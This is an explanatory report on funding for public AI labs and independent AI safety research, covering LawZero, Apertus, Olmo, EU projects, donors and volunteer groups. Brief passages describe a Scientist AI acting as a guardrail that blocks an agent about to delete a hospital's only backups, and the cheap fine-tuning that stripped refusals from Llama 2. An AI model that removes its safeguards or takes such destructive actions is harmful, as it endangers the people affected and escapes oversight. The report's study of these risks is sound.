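LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that only explains and predicts, while most AI companies are building agents. BetaKit's *Canada’s Bengio brothers offer new AI critiques, solutions* describes Scientist AI as supporting people in important tasks rather than replacing them. It would have no memory or goals and could serve as a check on other companies' agents.

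Bengio and colleagues set out the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another part answers questions by weighing those theories. Before an agent takes an action a, the system would estimate the chance of harm:

P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | T, a)

Here D is the data, T is a theory, and the sum is over all the theories. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. The system assigns a 90% probability to the folder holding temporary files, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% probability to it holding a hospital's only backups, in which case the chance is 60%. The overall chance of harm is about 6%. With a limit of 1%, the system would block the deletion, while a system that used only its most probable theory would allow it.

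Nobody can list every theory, so the system would have to approximate the sum with a neural network. Such approximations tend to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where a guardrail matters most. Somebody also has to define harm and choose the limit. A good predictor isn't safe for everyone to use, because a user could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some goal and then carry out the answers.

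By early 2026, the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In September, Canada and Germany jointly committed up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026), or roughly US$215 million. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the organisation will open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with two data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C.

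These plans suit the two funders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised the investment for strengthening "Canada's sovereign AI capacity". LawZero says it is a nonprofit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, yet the two governments may now give it about six times what donors had given by August 2025. Having two government funders helps a little, since LawZero would keep some support if one lost interest or wanted a product it could sell. Neither government makes frontier models, so the conflict of interest is milder than it would be if OpenAI funded LawZero.

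The more serious worry is that LawZero will be too late. US$215 million would cover Anthropic's compute and infrastructure for about two days, and that spending is still growing fast. By the time a Scientist AI works, the agents it was supposed to check may be far more capable than it is. Bengio told The Logic that it would be a "huge mistake" to think it was too late to catch up, though he was talking about middle powers in general.

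LawZero can be useful without catching up to the frontier labs. If half of the money were spent on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, it would buy around 50 million GPU-hours, more than Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. That is plenty to test whether the method works on moderately sized models. But the method protects people only if the companies that run the strongest agents adopt it, and a guardrail that slows an agent down or blocks too many harmless actions will be unpopular. LawZero's success therefore depends partly on whether governments are willing to require such checks.

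### Apertus

Apertus, Latin for "open", is a language model from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) lists 17 core team members, three leaders and 70 other contributors.

The team trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and token, so a quick estimate of the compute is

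6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

The team estimates that training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of California's legal threshold for a frontier model.

The team trained the model on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 GPUs, using between 2,048 and 4,096 of them over several months. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and other lost time. The team thinks it could now train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including such losses. That would take 8.8 million GPU-hours, worth nearly $18 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

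The project needed engineers as well as GPUs. Early runs were slow and erratic because the storage system couldn't keep up and a fault in the GPU driver kept interrupting the processors. A separate fault in Linux crashed whole machines. CSCS engineers worked with the hardware suppliers to fix these problems. A university that had the GPUs but not the engineers might never have finished.

The table gives percentage scores for the base models, before any training as chatbots, from tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran.

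| Test | Apertus 70B | Olmo 2 32B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (average) | 67.5 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
| Factual knowledge (average) | 58.9 | 62.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 57.0 | 50.6 | 64.1 | 69.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 60.2 | 62.4 | 68.6 | 72.7 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues call Apertus the leading fully open model of its time. This is fair for multilingual work, since about 40% of its training text was not in English and the data covered 1,811 languages. But Ai2's Olmo 2 did better on general knowledge with less than half as many parameters. An American and a Chinese model also both knew more about Switzerland than Apertus did (last row), which weakens the case for building a national model for its local knowledge. Apertus was also weak at mathematics and programming, partly because the team had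 not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All four models are now far behind the frontier.

The stronger case for Apertus is that other people can study the model and how it was trained. The team released the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data, the tests, and copies of the model from different stages of training. The team had also inserted some texts into the training data a known number of times to see whether the model would memorise them.

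Researchers need open training data as well as open weights to study memorisation. If a model with only open weights fails to recite a novel, they can't tell whether it didn't memorise the book or was never trained on it. They can check with Apertus, because its training data is open. During training, the Apertus team left scattered tokens out of the error calculation, so the model was never trained to predict every token in a passage. Even after 128 exposures to a text, it could rarely repeat it word for word. The exceptions were mostly repetitive passages, such as templates.

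The data also served as a test of legal compliance. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to ask automated programs not to copy their pages. The team applied the requests in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well, which removed pages collected before their publisher opted out. Outsiders can inspect how the filter worked and measure how much it reduced performance. With a closed or open-weight model, they would have to rely on the developer's account.

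### Olmo and its American funding

Fully open models also help later teams build their own. Before its main training run, the Swiss team tested its changes on small versions of Olmo 2 and found that they made training 30% to 40% more efficient. It could make this comparison because Ai2 had published the training recipe.

Ai2 is a private nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, so Olmo began with philanthropic money. Olmo became partly a public project in August 2025, when NSF committed $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million over five years for open models that scientists can adapt to their own fields. Several universities are taking part, including the University of Washington.

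The grant averages about $30 million a year. That would cover the compute for one model like Olmo 3 each year, estimated at $12 million to $29 million, though at the top of that range almost nothing would be left for salaries. The grant couldn't pay for a model many times larger.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, and an improved Olmo 3.1 in December. The updated reasoning model came mostly from three more weeks of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, which is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or $226,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A well-funded university group could afford to repeat or vary an experiment like that, because Ai2 has already paid for the expensive stages and published the intermediate models.

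NVIDIA gives part of its share as its own chips and software. Its interests differ from those of a frontier lab because it sells more chips when more people can train models. It therefore has good reason to support open research, but little reason to fund work on cheaper alternatives to its hardware.

### Versions of a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of equipment that no single country could easily afford. Each pays according to national income and has one vote on the governing council. People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually like that arrangement, but they disagree about what the laboratory should do.

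LAION, a German nonprofit known for open datasets, started a petition in 2023 for a public supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips, on which researchers would train open models. In *CERN for AI* (2024), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed a laboratory that would be closer to a public rival to the frontier labs. It estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years and wanted the laboratory to focus on trustworthy AI. Its later blueprint would give programme directors broad freedom to choose projects, as DARPA does, and let trusted countries outside the EU join.

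Other versions put safety first. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, considers an international project that would do only safety research, with access to the companies' most advanced models. It notes that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies, which might also refuse to share their models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes the most radical version, in which a single high-security laboratory would develop the most advanced AI while governments banned everyone else in the world from doing so.

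Voting rules that suit one of these plans could ruin another. A laboratory that publishes everything can have loose membership rules, but one with a world monopoly on dangerous technology would need inspections, enforcement and a way to deal with a member that wanted the technology for its army. Kettmaier (2026) argues in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca* that the central questions are about power: who owns the infrastructure, who governs it, and which communities benefit.

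### Where the comparison with physics fails

Unlike CERN, which has no corporate competitors in building particle colliders, a public AI laboratory would compete with several of the richest companies in the world for chips and staff. In 2021, the top earners among industry's AI researchers already made nearly five times as much as their academic counterparts.

CERN's equipment also lasts much longer than AI hardware. Its main collider began running in 2008 and should still be in use in the 2030s. GPUs from 2008 are useless for modern AI, and even a leading machine falls behind within a few years. An AI laboratory would therefore need to replace its main machine about every five years, and it would be hard to get twenty governments to commit to funding that.

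Another difference is that member countries would have much stronger reasons to argue over who sees AI results. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results, which is easy to accept for findings such as the mass of a particle. AI results can be worth billions to a company and useful to an army or a criminal.

CERN went to a company for help with AI. In October 2026 it agreed to develop models with the French firm Mistral, according to Nikhef's *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*. This suggests that companies now have much of the practical knowledge of AI, though it is hardly a failure on CERN's part, since its field is physics.

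The comparison with CERN holds up better when it is about sharing costs. Several European countries have strong universities and public supercomputers, but none has all the resources it needs. They could reasonably pool their money for research that none would fund alone, without expecting the result to look like CERN.

### What the European Union has started

The European Commission promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources, as EUbusiness reported, and in late 2025 it began a €107 million pilot to coordinate AI for science. Its biggest spending, however, is on computing facilities. In July 2026 it offered €10 billion for seven "gigafactories" and hoped to attract another €20 billion of private money, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The Commission had received 77 informal proposals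 from 16 countries before the official call. Companies will bid to build the sites, which the Commission wants for complex industrial uses, so these shared facilities have only a loose connection to academic research.

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is much closer to a laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit that will practise open science and look beyond large language models. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

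In its announcement, the Élysée justifies EFAI with the market-failure argument almost word for word, saying it is for research "too long-term for private venture capital alone" but too demanding for university groups. EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of Lidl's owner, have pledged €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to offer 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines.

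That is a lot of compute by academic standards, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. At $2 per GPU-hour, five years of it would be worth $1 billion. If a tenth of each year's supply went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, EFAI would have 10 million GPU-hours a year for them, more than Apertus used but only a third of what Meta needed for its largest Llama 3.1 model. A single gigafactory could provide a full year's supply in six weeks.

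So EFAI can't match the frontier labs by doing what they do, even though Telecompaper's summary says it will work on frontier models. It could do well by exploring different approaches at a scale that universities can't reach, but that depends on who chooses the projects. AMD is supplying the chips for LUMI-AI and has an interest in research that runs well on them. Governments will want new companies and less dependence on foreign technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said at the same meeting in Paris that Europe should invest where that dependence is riskiest. A ten-year project on an unfashionable idea may look poor by those standards.

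### The danger of speeding things up

Some people who worry about AI safety oppose more public money for capable AI. A new laboratory adds a competitor to a race they already consider too fast, and if it publishes its methods, its competitors can use them. An open model also gives its abilities to people its developers will never meet. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas a company that controls access to its model can cut off a customer who uses it to plan an attack.

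Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection once the weights are public. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the refusals from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot with one GPU and less than $200. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that people can undo such training, so they didn't try to make Apertus resistant to users who trick a model into misbehaving. They leave that protection to whoever runs the model as a service. On one standard set of harmful requests, Apertus 70B gave a harmful response 32% of the time, compared with 23% for Olmo 2 32B.

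The harm this adds depends on what is already available. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to choose Apertus when companies have released much stronger open-weight models. Today's public models therefore add very little danger. But the objection gets stronger as public projects succeed. A €35 billion laboratory that reached the frontier and published everything would be a serious risk, and its supporters couldn't defend it by citing the low risk from Apertus.

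A publicly funded laboratory could publish its methods and data but restrict access to its strongest models, either by giving the weights only to researchers it had vetted or by letting outsiders run experiments on its own servers. This would keep much of the scientific value of open release and give academics far better access than they have to closed company models. However, the laboratory would become a target for thieves and need expensive security. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, and those decisions could favour well-known universities.

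Another option is to fund only safety work, as LawZero's backers intend. This avoids adding another competitor to the race, but safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. OpenAI's work on training models to follow human preferences began largely as safety research, and it helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A Scientist AI that predicted the world accurately would also be extremely valuable for other purposes. Still, a safety mission influences what a laboratory builds, and a laboratory that doesn't need to sell anything is freer to withhold risky results.

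The third reply is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that people can extract less of it from the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after extra training on as many as 300 million tokens of such text, and the researchers measured no loss of general ability. The models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt, so filtering won't stop an agent that can search for it online.

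A much larger commercial test came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Filtering doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. Moonshot published the weights in November.

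The two results probably differ because making a biological weapon requires specialised facts that developers may be able to remove from the training data, whereas hacking relies heavily on programming and patient reasoning, which every developer wants a model to learn. A public laboratory that plans to release a model's weights can therefore use filtering as part of its protection against biological misuse, but to protect against cyberattacks it would have to limit the model's general ability or restrict who gets it.

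## Who pays for independent safety research

Safety researchers outside the AI companies have long relied on a few rich donors. Governments and the companies themselves now contribute too, but one donor organisation is still far larger than the rest.

### The largest donor

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises wealthy donors on which grants to make. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organisation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

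Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the $160 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well the group hires and how much compute it needs. Coefficient Giving is currently its only funder, but Resolution hopes to find others once it has results.

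A big donor can move quickly. Coefficient Giving first talked to Jacob Tsimerman, the founder of an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved $10 million for the institute 12 days later. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grant investigator.

The drawback is that applicants have few alternatives if those two people say no. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical article about the field, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group that asked for $1 million and didn't get it. He described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." He may be biased because his group was rejected, but he was right that few other donors could give that much. The article is less reliable on totals. It puts the funder's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, less than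 the funder's own figure for 2025 alone.

### Redwood Research's missing revenue

Redwood Research studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are trying to cause harm. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites this drop as a warning about fragile funding. Both figures match the tax data in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

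| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $22,060 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Multi-year grants explain much of this pattern. American nonprofits normally record an unconditional grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, even if they will spend it later. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for Redwood over 18 months, or until about February 2024. Redwood's contributions for 2022 were large enough to include the whole grant. Open Philanthropy recommended another $5.3 million in June 2023. Redwood therefore started 2024 with nearly three times what it spent that year, and ended it with enough for two more years at the same rate.

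The grants don't fully explain why Redwood shrank. It received no large new grant in 2024, but it had already begun to shrink by then. Four of the technical staff listed in its 2023 filing left during 2023, and its spending fell by 77% in 2024. Spending probably fell partly because Constellation, a shared office for safety researchers that Redwood had run, became a separate organisation. The filings don't show whether Redwood sought money in 2024 and failed to get it or didn't need any.

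So Redwood's funding didn't collapse in 2024, despite the drop in reported revenue, but it did depend heavily on one donor, Open Philanthropy. The three rounds of grants, including the $9.4 million Open Philanthropy recommended in 2021, total $25.4 million, or 72% of the contributions Redwood reported from 2021 to 2024. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who both worked for Open Philanthropy, also served on Redwood's board, Karnofsky until November 2023 and Cotra until August 2024.

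In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. That is about $35 million a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. A group that expands that fast on one grant may have to lay off many people if the donor doesn't renew it.

### FAR.AI and its several funders

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems and runs events for safety researchers, appears to have avoided this problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters for 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and start a team working on technical questions in AI policy.

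Most of the money nevertheless came from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which copies the funder's grant records, shows a grant of $28.7 million over three years in September 2025. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* shows another $6.65 million over two years from April 2025. Together these come to $35.3 million, so FAR.AI's total must have been well above $30 million unless it left out the April grant.

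Unlike Redwood, FAR.AI took in far more than it spent in 2024. According to the tax data in Longterm Wiki, it had revenue of $24.3 million, spent $8.6 million, and ended the year with net assets of $22.5 million. Both groups had more than two years' spending in reserve, though their revenue alone would suggest that Redwood was close to collapse and FAR.AI was thriving. Reserves and the end dates of grants are a better guide to a nonprofit's security than one year's revenue.

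Open Philanthropy also pays for some of the grants that FAR.AI makes to academics and independent researchers. *Grantmaking*, on FAR.AI's website, describes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy for this purpose. FAR.AI considers only people whom established experts nominate, because it has too few staff to assess open applications. A professor who doesn't know any of these experts is therefore unlikely to receive a grant.

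### Living on smaller donations

An organisation with many donors can still rely heavily on one funder and have unpredictable income. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 people gave $1.8 million, more than 70% of it from Christmas Day onwards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, nearly half of the money raised. MIRI could not tell until the last week of the year how much it would have to spend.

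Apart Research, a smaller nonprofit, once gave itself 21 days to raise $954,800, roughly a year's costs for eight staff. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* notes that the group had warned it might close or shrink drastically. Coefficient Giving's millions make a group like Redwood dependent on one funder, but Apart's staff might reasonably have preferred that dependence to the risk of closing.

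### Government programmes

AISI, the British institute that tests models, also runs the Alignment Project, one of the main public grant programmes for alignment research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the project's total funding as £27 million. That combines money from the UK and other governments with contributions from charities and companies. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

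The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans before expert reviewers and a moderation board made a final assessment. The overall success rate was 7.5%, less than half of NSF's in 2025. This suggests that the field could absorb more money, although the first application may have been much quicker to write than an NSF proposal.

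The Alignment Project's winners included LawZero and a group of economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed almost ten times the Alignment Project's entire fund. But a government programme gives researchers a second set of judges, and an open call can reach people private donors have never met.

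Public and private money often mix, so the people judging grant proposals are less separate than they look. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Open Philanthropy was a formal partner in NSF's $10.9 million AI safety programme.

### Money from the AI companies

Companies support outside safety research in several ways besides contributing to pooled funds like AISI's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with about $10 million to start. The fund is one of FAR.AI's supporters. Companies also give researchers free use of their models, hire outside groups for specific studies, and run fellowships in which early-career researchers work with company staff. Fellows can learn a great deal, but the hope of a job at the company may discourage them from criticizing it later.

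Company grant programmes can quickly lose their internal sponsors. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for safety research, alongside the work of its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team five months later. Grant recipients could still do their projects, but the team most interested in the results no longer existed.

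The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger donor. This nonprofit owns a stake in OpenAI worth more than $100 billion, and in early 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum is under 1% of its assets, whereas American private foundations normally have to pay out about 5% a year. The Foundation will divide the money among medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, children's use of AI and model safety.

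Some critics thought the plan was worse than it looked, because good deeds would make OpenAI harder to criticise. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked this argument. She said that curing diseases is good and that people shouldn't treat a useful programme as worse than a useless one merely because it improves the giver's reputation. She was happy for people to criticise the resilience work if it turned out badly. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, asked in reply, "what did you think that opposition-capture would look like?" He expected a company that wanted to quieten its critics to offer them things of real value. He agreed that people should recognise good work as good, but thought the danger outweighed the benefit in this case.

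Piper is right about the value of the grants, since a treatment for Alzheimer's disease works equally well whoever paid for it. Habryka's worry is more convincing when the recipient's job is to judge OpenAI. A medical laboratory wouldn't investigate the company's safety tests anyway, so its gratitude does the public little harm, but a safety group that tones down a report to protect its next grant could do a lot. The direct evidence that company money changes AI researchers' findings is still mostly testimony. But a funder doesn't need proof of bias to
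 direct company money to medical laboratories and similar recipients, and look for other money for groups that evaluate the company.

### Rules for accepting money

METR has one of the strictest funding policies. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people at the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office.

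METR's ban on donations from lab employees is stricter than its earlier policy. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from lab employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). The new rule could cost METR a lot of money, because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI may be among the field's biggest donors over the next few years. Barnes also said limited funds made it harder for METR to recruit people whom AI companies were offering far more money.

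METR still accepts "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If METR's staff use AI as heavily as OpenAI's do, this support could be worth more than many cash grants. The companies can withdraw it at any time, as with the credits that companies give to NAIRR.

FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies market rates where practical, so that its donors don't subsidise them, but limits revenue from commercial AI developers to 10% of its annual total. It keeps the right to publish findings that aren't confidential and has turned down contracts that would have restricted that right. It may agree not to discuss a model before release, but it never signs agreements that limit what it can say about a public model.

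Limiting company funding to a share of yearly revenue can produce odd results because grants arrive unevenly. In 2024, a 10% limit would have allowed FAR.AI to earn $2.4 million from companies, more than a quarter of what it spent that year, but Redwood only $2,206. A limit based on spending, or on average revenue over several years, would work better.

Epoch AI relies mainly on disclosure and editorial control. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. Its *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount, and Epoch AI's larger contracts with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Readers can calculate from the list that Coefficient Giving provided about 95% of the donations with stated amounts, but disclosure does not reduce Epoch AI's dependence on that funder.

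A pooled fund protects researchers by putting an intermediary between them and the donor. UK AISI announced OpenAI's contribution together with the first 60 winners, so the company probably had little influence over that round. The protection would be weaker if a later round needed OpenAI's money to go ahead, because the organisers might avoid projects that would embarrass the company. OpenAI would reduce this risk by promising several years' money in advance and taking no seat on the selection panel.

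Rules about company money can also miss philanthropists' personal and financial ties to those companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The article found no evidence that this had affected any grants. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, and METR receives money that his Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends. SaferAI still lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so such ties don't prevent criticism. But SaferAI should at least publish a policy on conflicts of interest, which it doesn't do now.

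### Quick grants, fellowships, centres and levies

Funders have to choose how to give as well as how much. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Method | Speed | Independence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fast grants | Days or weeks | Depends on who picks the projects | Often a few months of work |
| Fellowships | Months | Weaker if a company pays and supervises | One term, unless a job follows |
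| Multi-year grants to centres | Usually months | Weak if there is only one donor | Two to five years |
| Compulsory levy | Years, since it needs a law | Strong if a separate body awards the money | Strong while the law lasts |

Manifund, an online funding platform, makes small grants by giving budgets to people who know the field and letting them choose projects. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that 13 such people gave away $2 million in 2025. Its best-known success is a $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that its stake grew 53-fold, and argues that this grant alone would more than repay everything it has spent on the programme. That calculation values the research by Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant, which reflects one donor's opinion. Manifund also chose its examples from grants that succeeded. Still, small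 early grants helped some useful groups start when larger funders might not have noticed them.

Many of Manifund's best grant-makers have been lab employees, and Manifund now wants some of them to add their own money to the budgets they control. Lab employees know the science well, but they may not search very hard for projects that would embarrass their employers. METR does not accept donations from lab employees.

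A one-year grant can pay for a study, but centres need longer commitments. Few good researchers will move to a new institute that has money for only a year, and a year's funding can't cover a doctorate. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million over five years. Coefficient Giving's usual grants for AI governance are shorter, lasting one or two years and providing $200,000 to $2 million a year, according to *Request for Proposals*.

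A levy would make AI developers pay for safety research without letting them choose who does it. Britain already has such a levy on gambling companies. In April 2025 the government replaced their voluntary donations with a compulsory charge of 0.1% to 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the money goes to research, and UKRI, the national research funder, distributes that share.

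A 1% charge on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would raise nearly $400 million a year, based on its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Lawmakers could spare universities and start-ups by exempting developers with annual revenue below $500 million, the threshold in California's act.

Companies would lobby over the levy's rate and over who awards the money, and a government short of cash might divert it. Researchers might also be less willing to recommend slowing the industry down, because their budgets would grow with its spending. But under a levy, unlike any of the voluntary arrangements, no company could punish a critic by stopping its payments. Other donors would still have to fund the research until the levy took effect.

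### If powerful AI is only a few years away

A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or later. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within the next few years, and OpenAI aims to automate AI research in 2028. If these timelines are right, new doctoral students will finish too late to influence the most important decisions, and the money for their training would do more good at organisations that can use it now.

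Students do some independent research while they train. Tri Dao was still a doctoral student when he led the work on FlashAttention. In January 2024, Manifund's programme gave $190,000 to a project by a doctoral student and an undergraduate. They paid consultants to help write 3,600 questions testing whether AI models had dangerous knowledge. Manifund says the questions became the standard test for researchers trying to make models forget such knowledge.

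Funders can also recruit people who have already trained in another field. Bergemann and Morris don't need another doctorate to apply economics to AI, nor do the mathematicians Tsimerman hopes to attract. People earlier in their careers can take short courses such as MATS, which began as a side project of some Stanford affiliates with five fellows. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety or security. The programme accepts only 4% to 7% of applicants, so many fellows might have entered the field anyway. Some have joined the big AI companies, so charity is partly paying to train those companies' staff.

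The other main reply is that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving spreads its grants across a range of timelines, although it also has a team planning for a short one. It expects a wave of new donations and argues that organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend that money well. This is a good reason to expand research groups now, but it supports doctoral programmes only if those groups will still need new researchers in the 2030s.

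Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that powerful AI will arrive before a new group of students graduates, and doesn't count any research they do before then. The training then does good only in the other 40% of cases. To match a short fellowship programme that costs the same, the training would have to do two and a half times as much good in those cases as the fellowships do on average. That is possible, since a good researcher can work for decades and teach others. It is less likely if AI systems can do most of the research by then.

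## Volunteer and community research groups

Some people enter AI research without a doctorate or a fellowship by joining a volunteer group online. Anyone can join these grassroots research communities, most of the work is unpaid at first, and participants choose what to study. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group with no formal membership, in which people joined a public chat server, read the discussions and helped with whatever interested them.

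Phang and colleagues compare the group to an open-source software project such as Linux, an operating system that volunteers improve in public. The comparison works well for code and discussion but less well for large experiments. A programmer can fix a fault in Linux on a laptop and test it the same evening, but a large training run usually needs hundreds of GPUs in one place, and somebody has to provide them. In a company's user forum, which can also look like a research community, the company decides what to build and the members mostly help each other use it.

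### EleutherAI's attempt to copy GPT-3

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 for people who wanted to build a public version of GPT-3, which outsiders could use only with OpenAI's approval. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. EleutherAI (2021) recalled that they didn't expect to get very far, but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

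OpenAI had not released its training text, so the volunteers assembled their own 800-gigabyte collection, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. They first did their computing on chips that Google lent to researchers. The day after the Pile came out, they announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would supply GPUs under a deal that involved no payment. In return, the group would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

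In March 2021 EleutherAI released models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They had been in storage for months because the volunteers doubted that anyone would want such small models. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June and performed about as well as the GPT-3 version of similar size. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, came out in February 2022 and was briefly the largest English language model that anyone could download. The group never reached its original goal of a model the size of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. A worldwide GPU shortage had delayed its work, and the last training run crashed more than once because people forgot to clear the disk.

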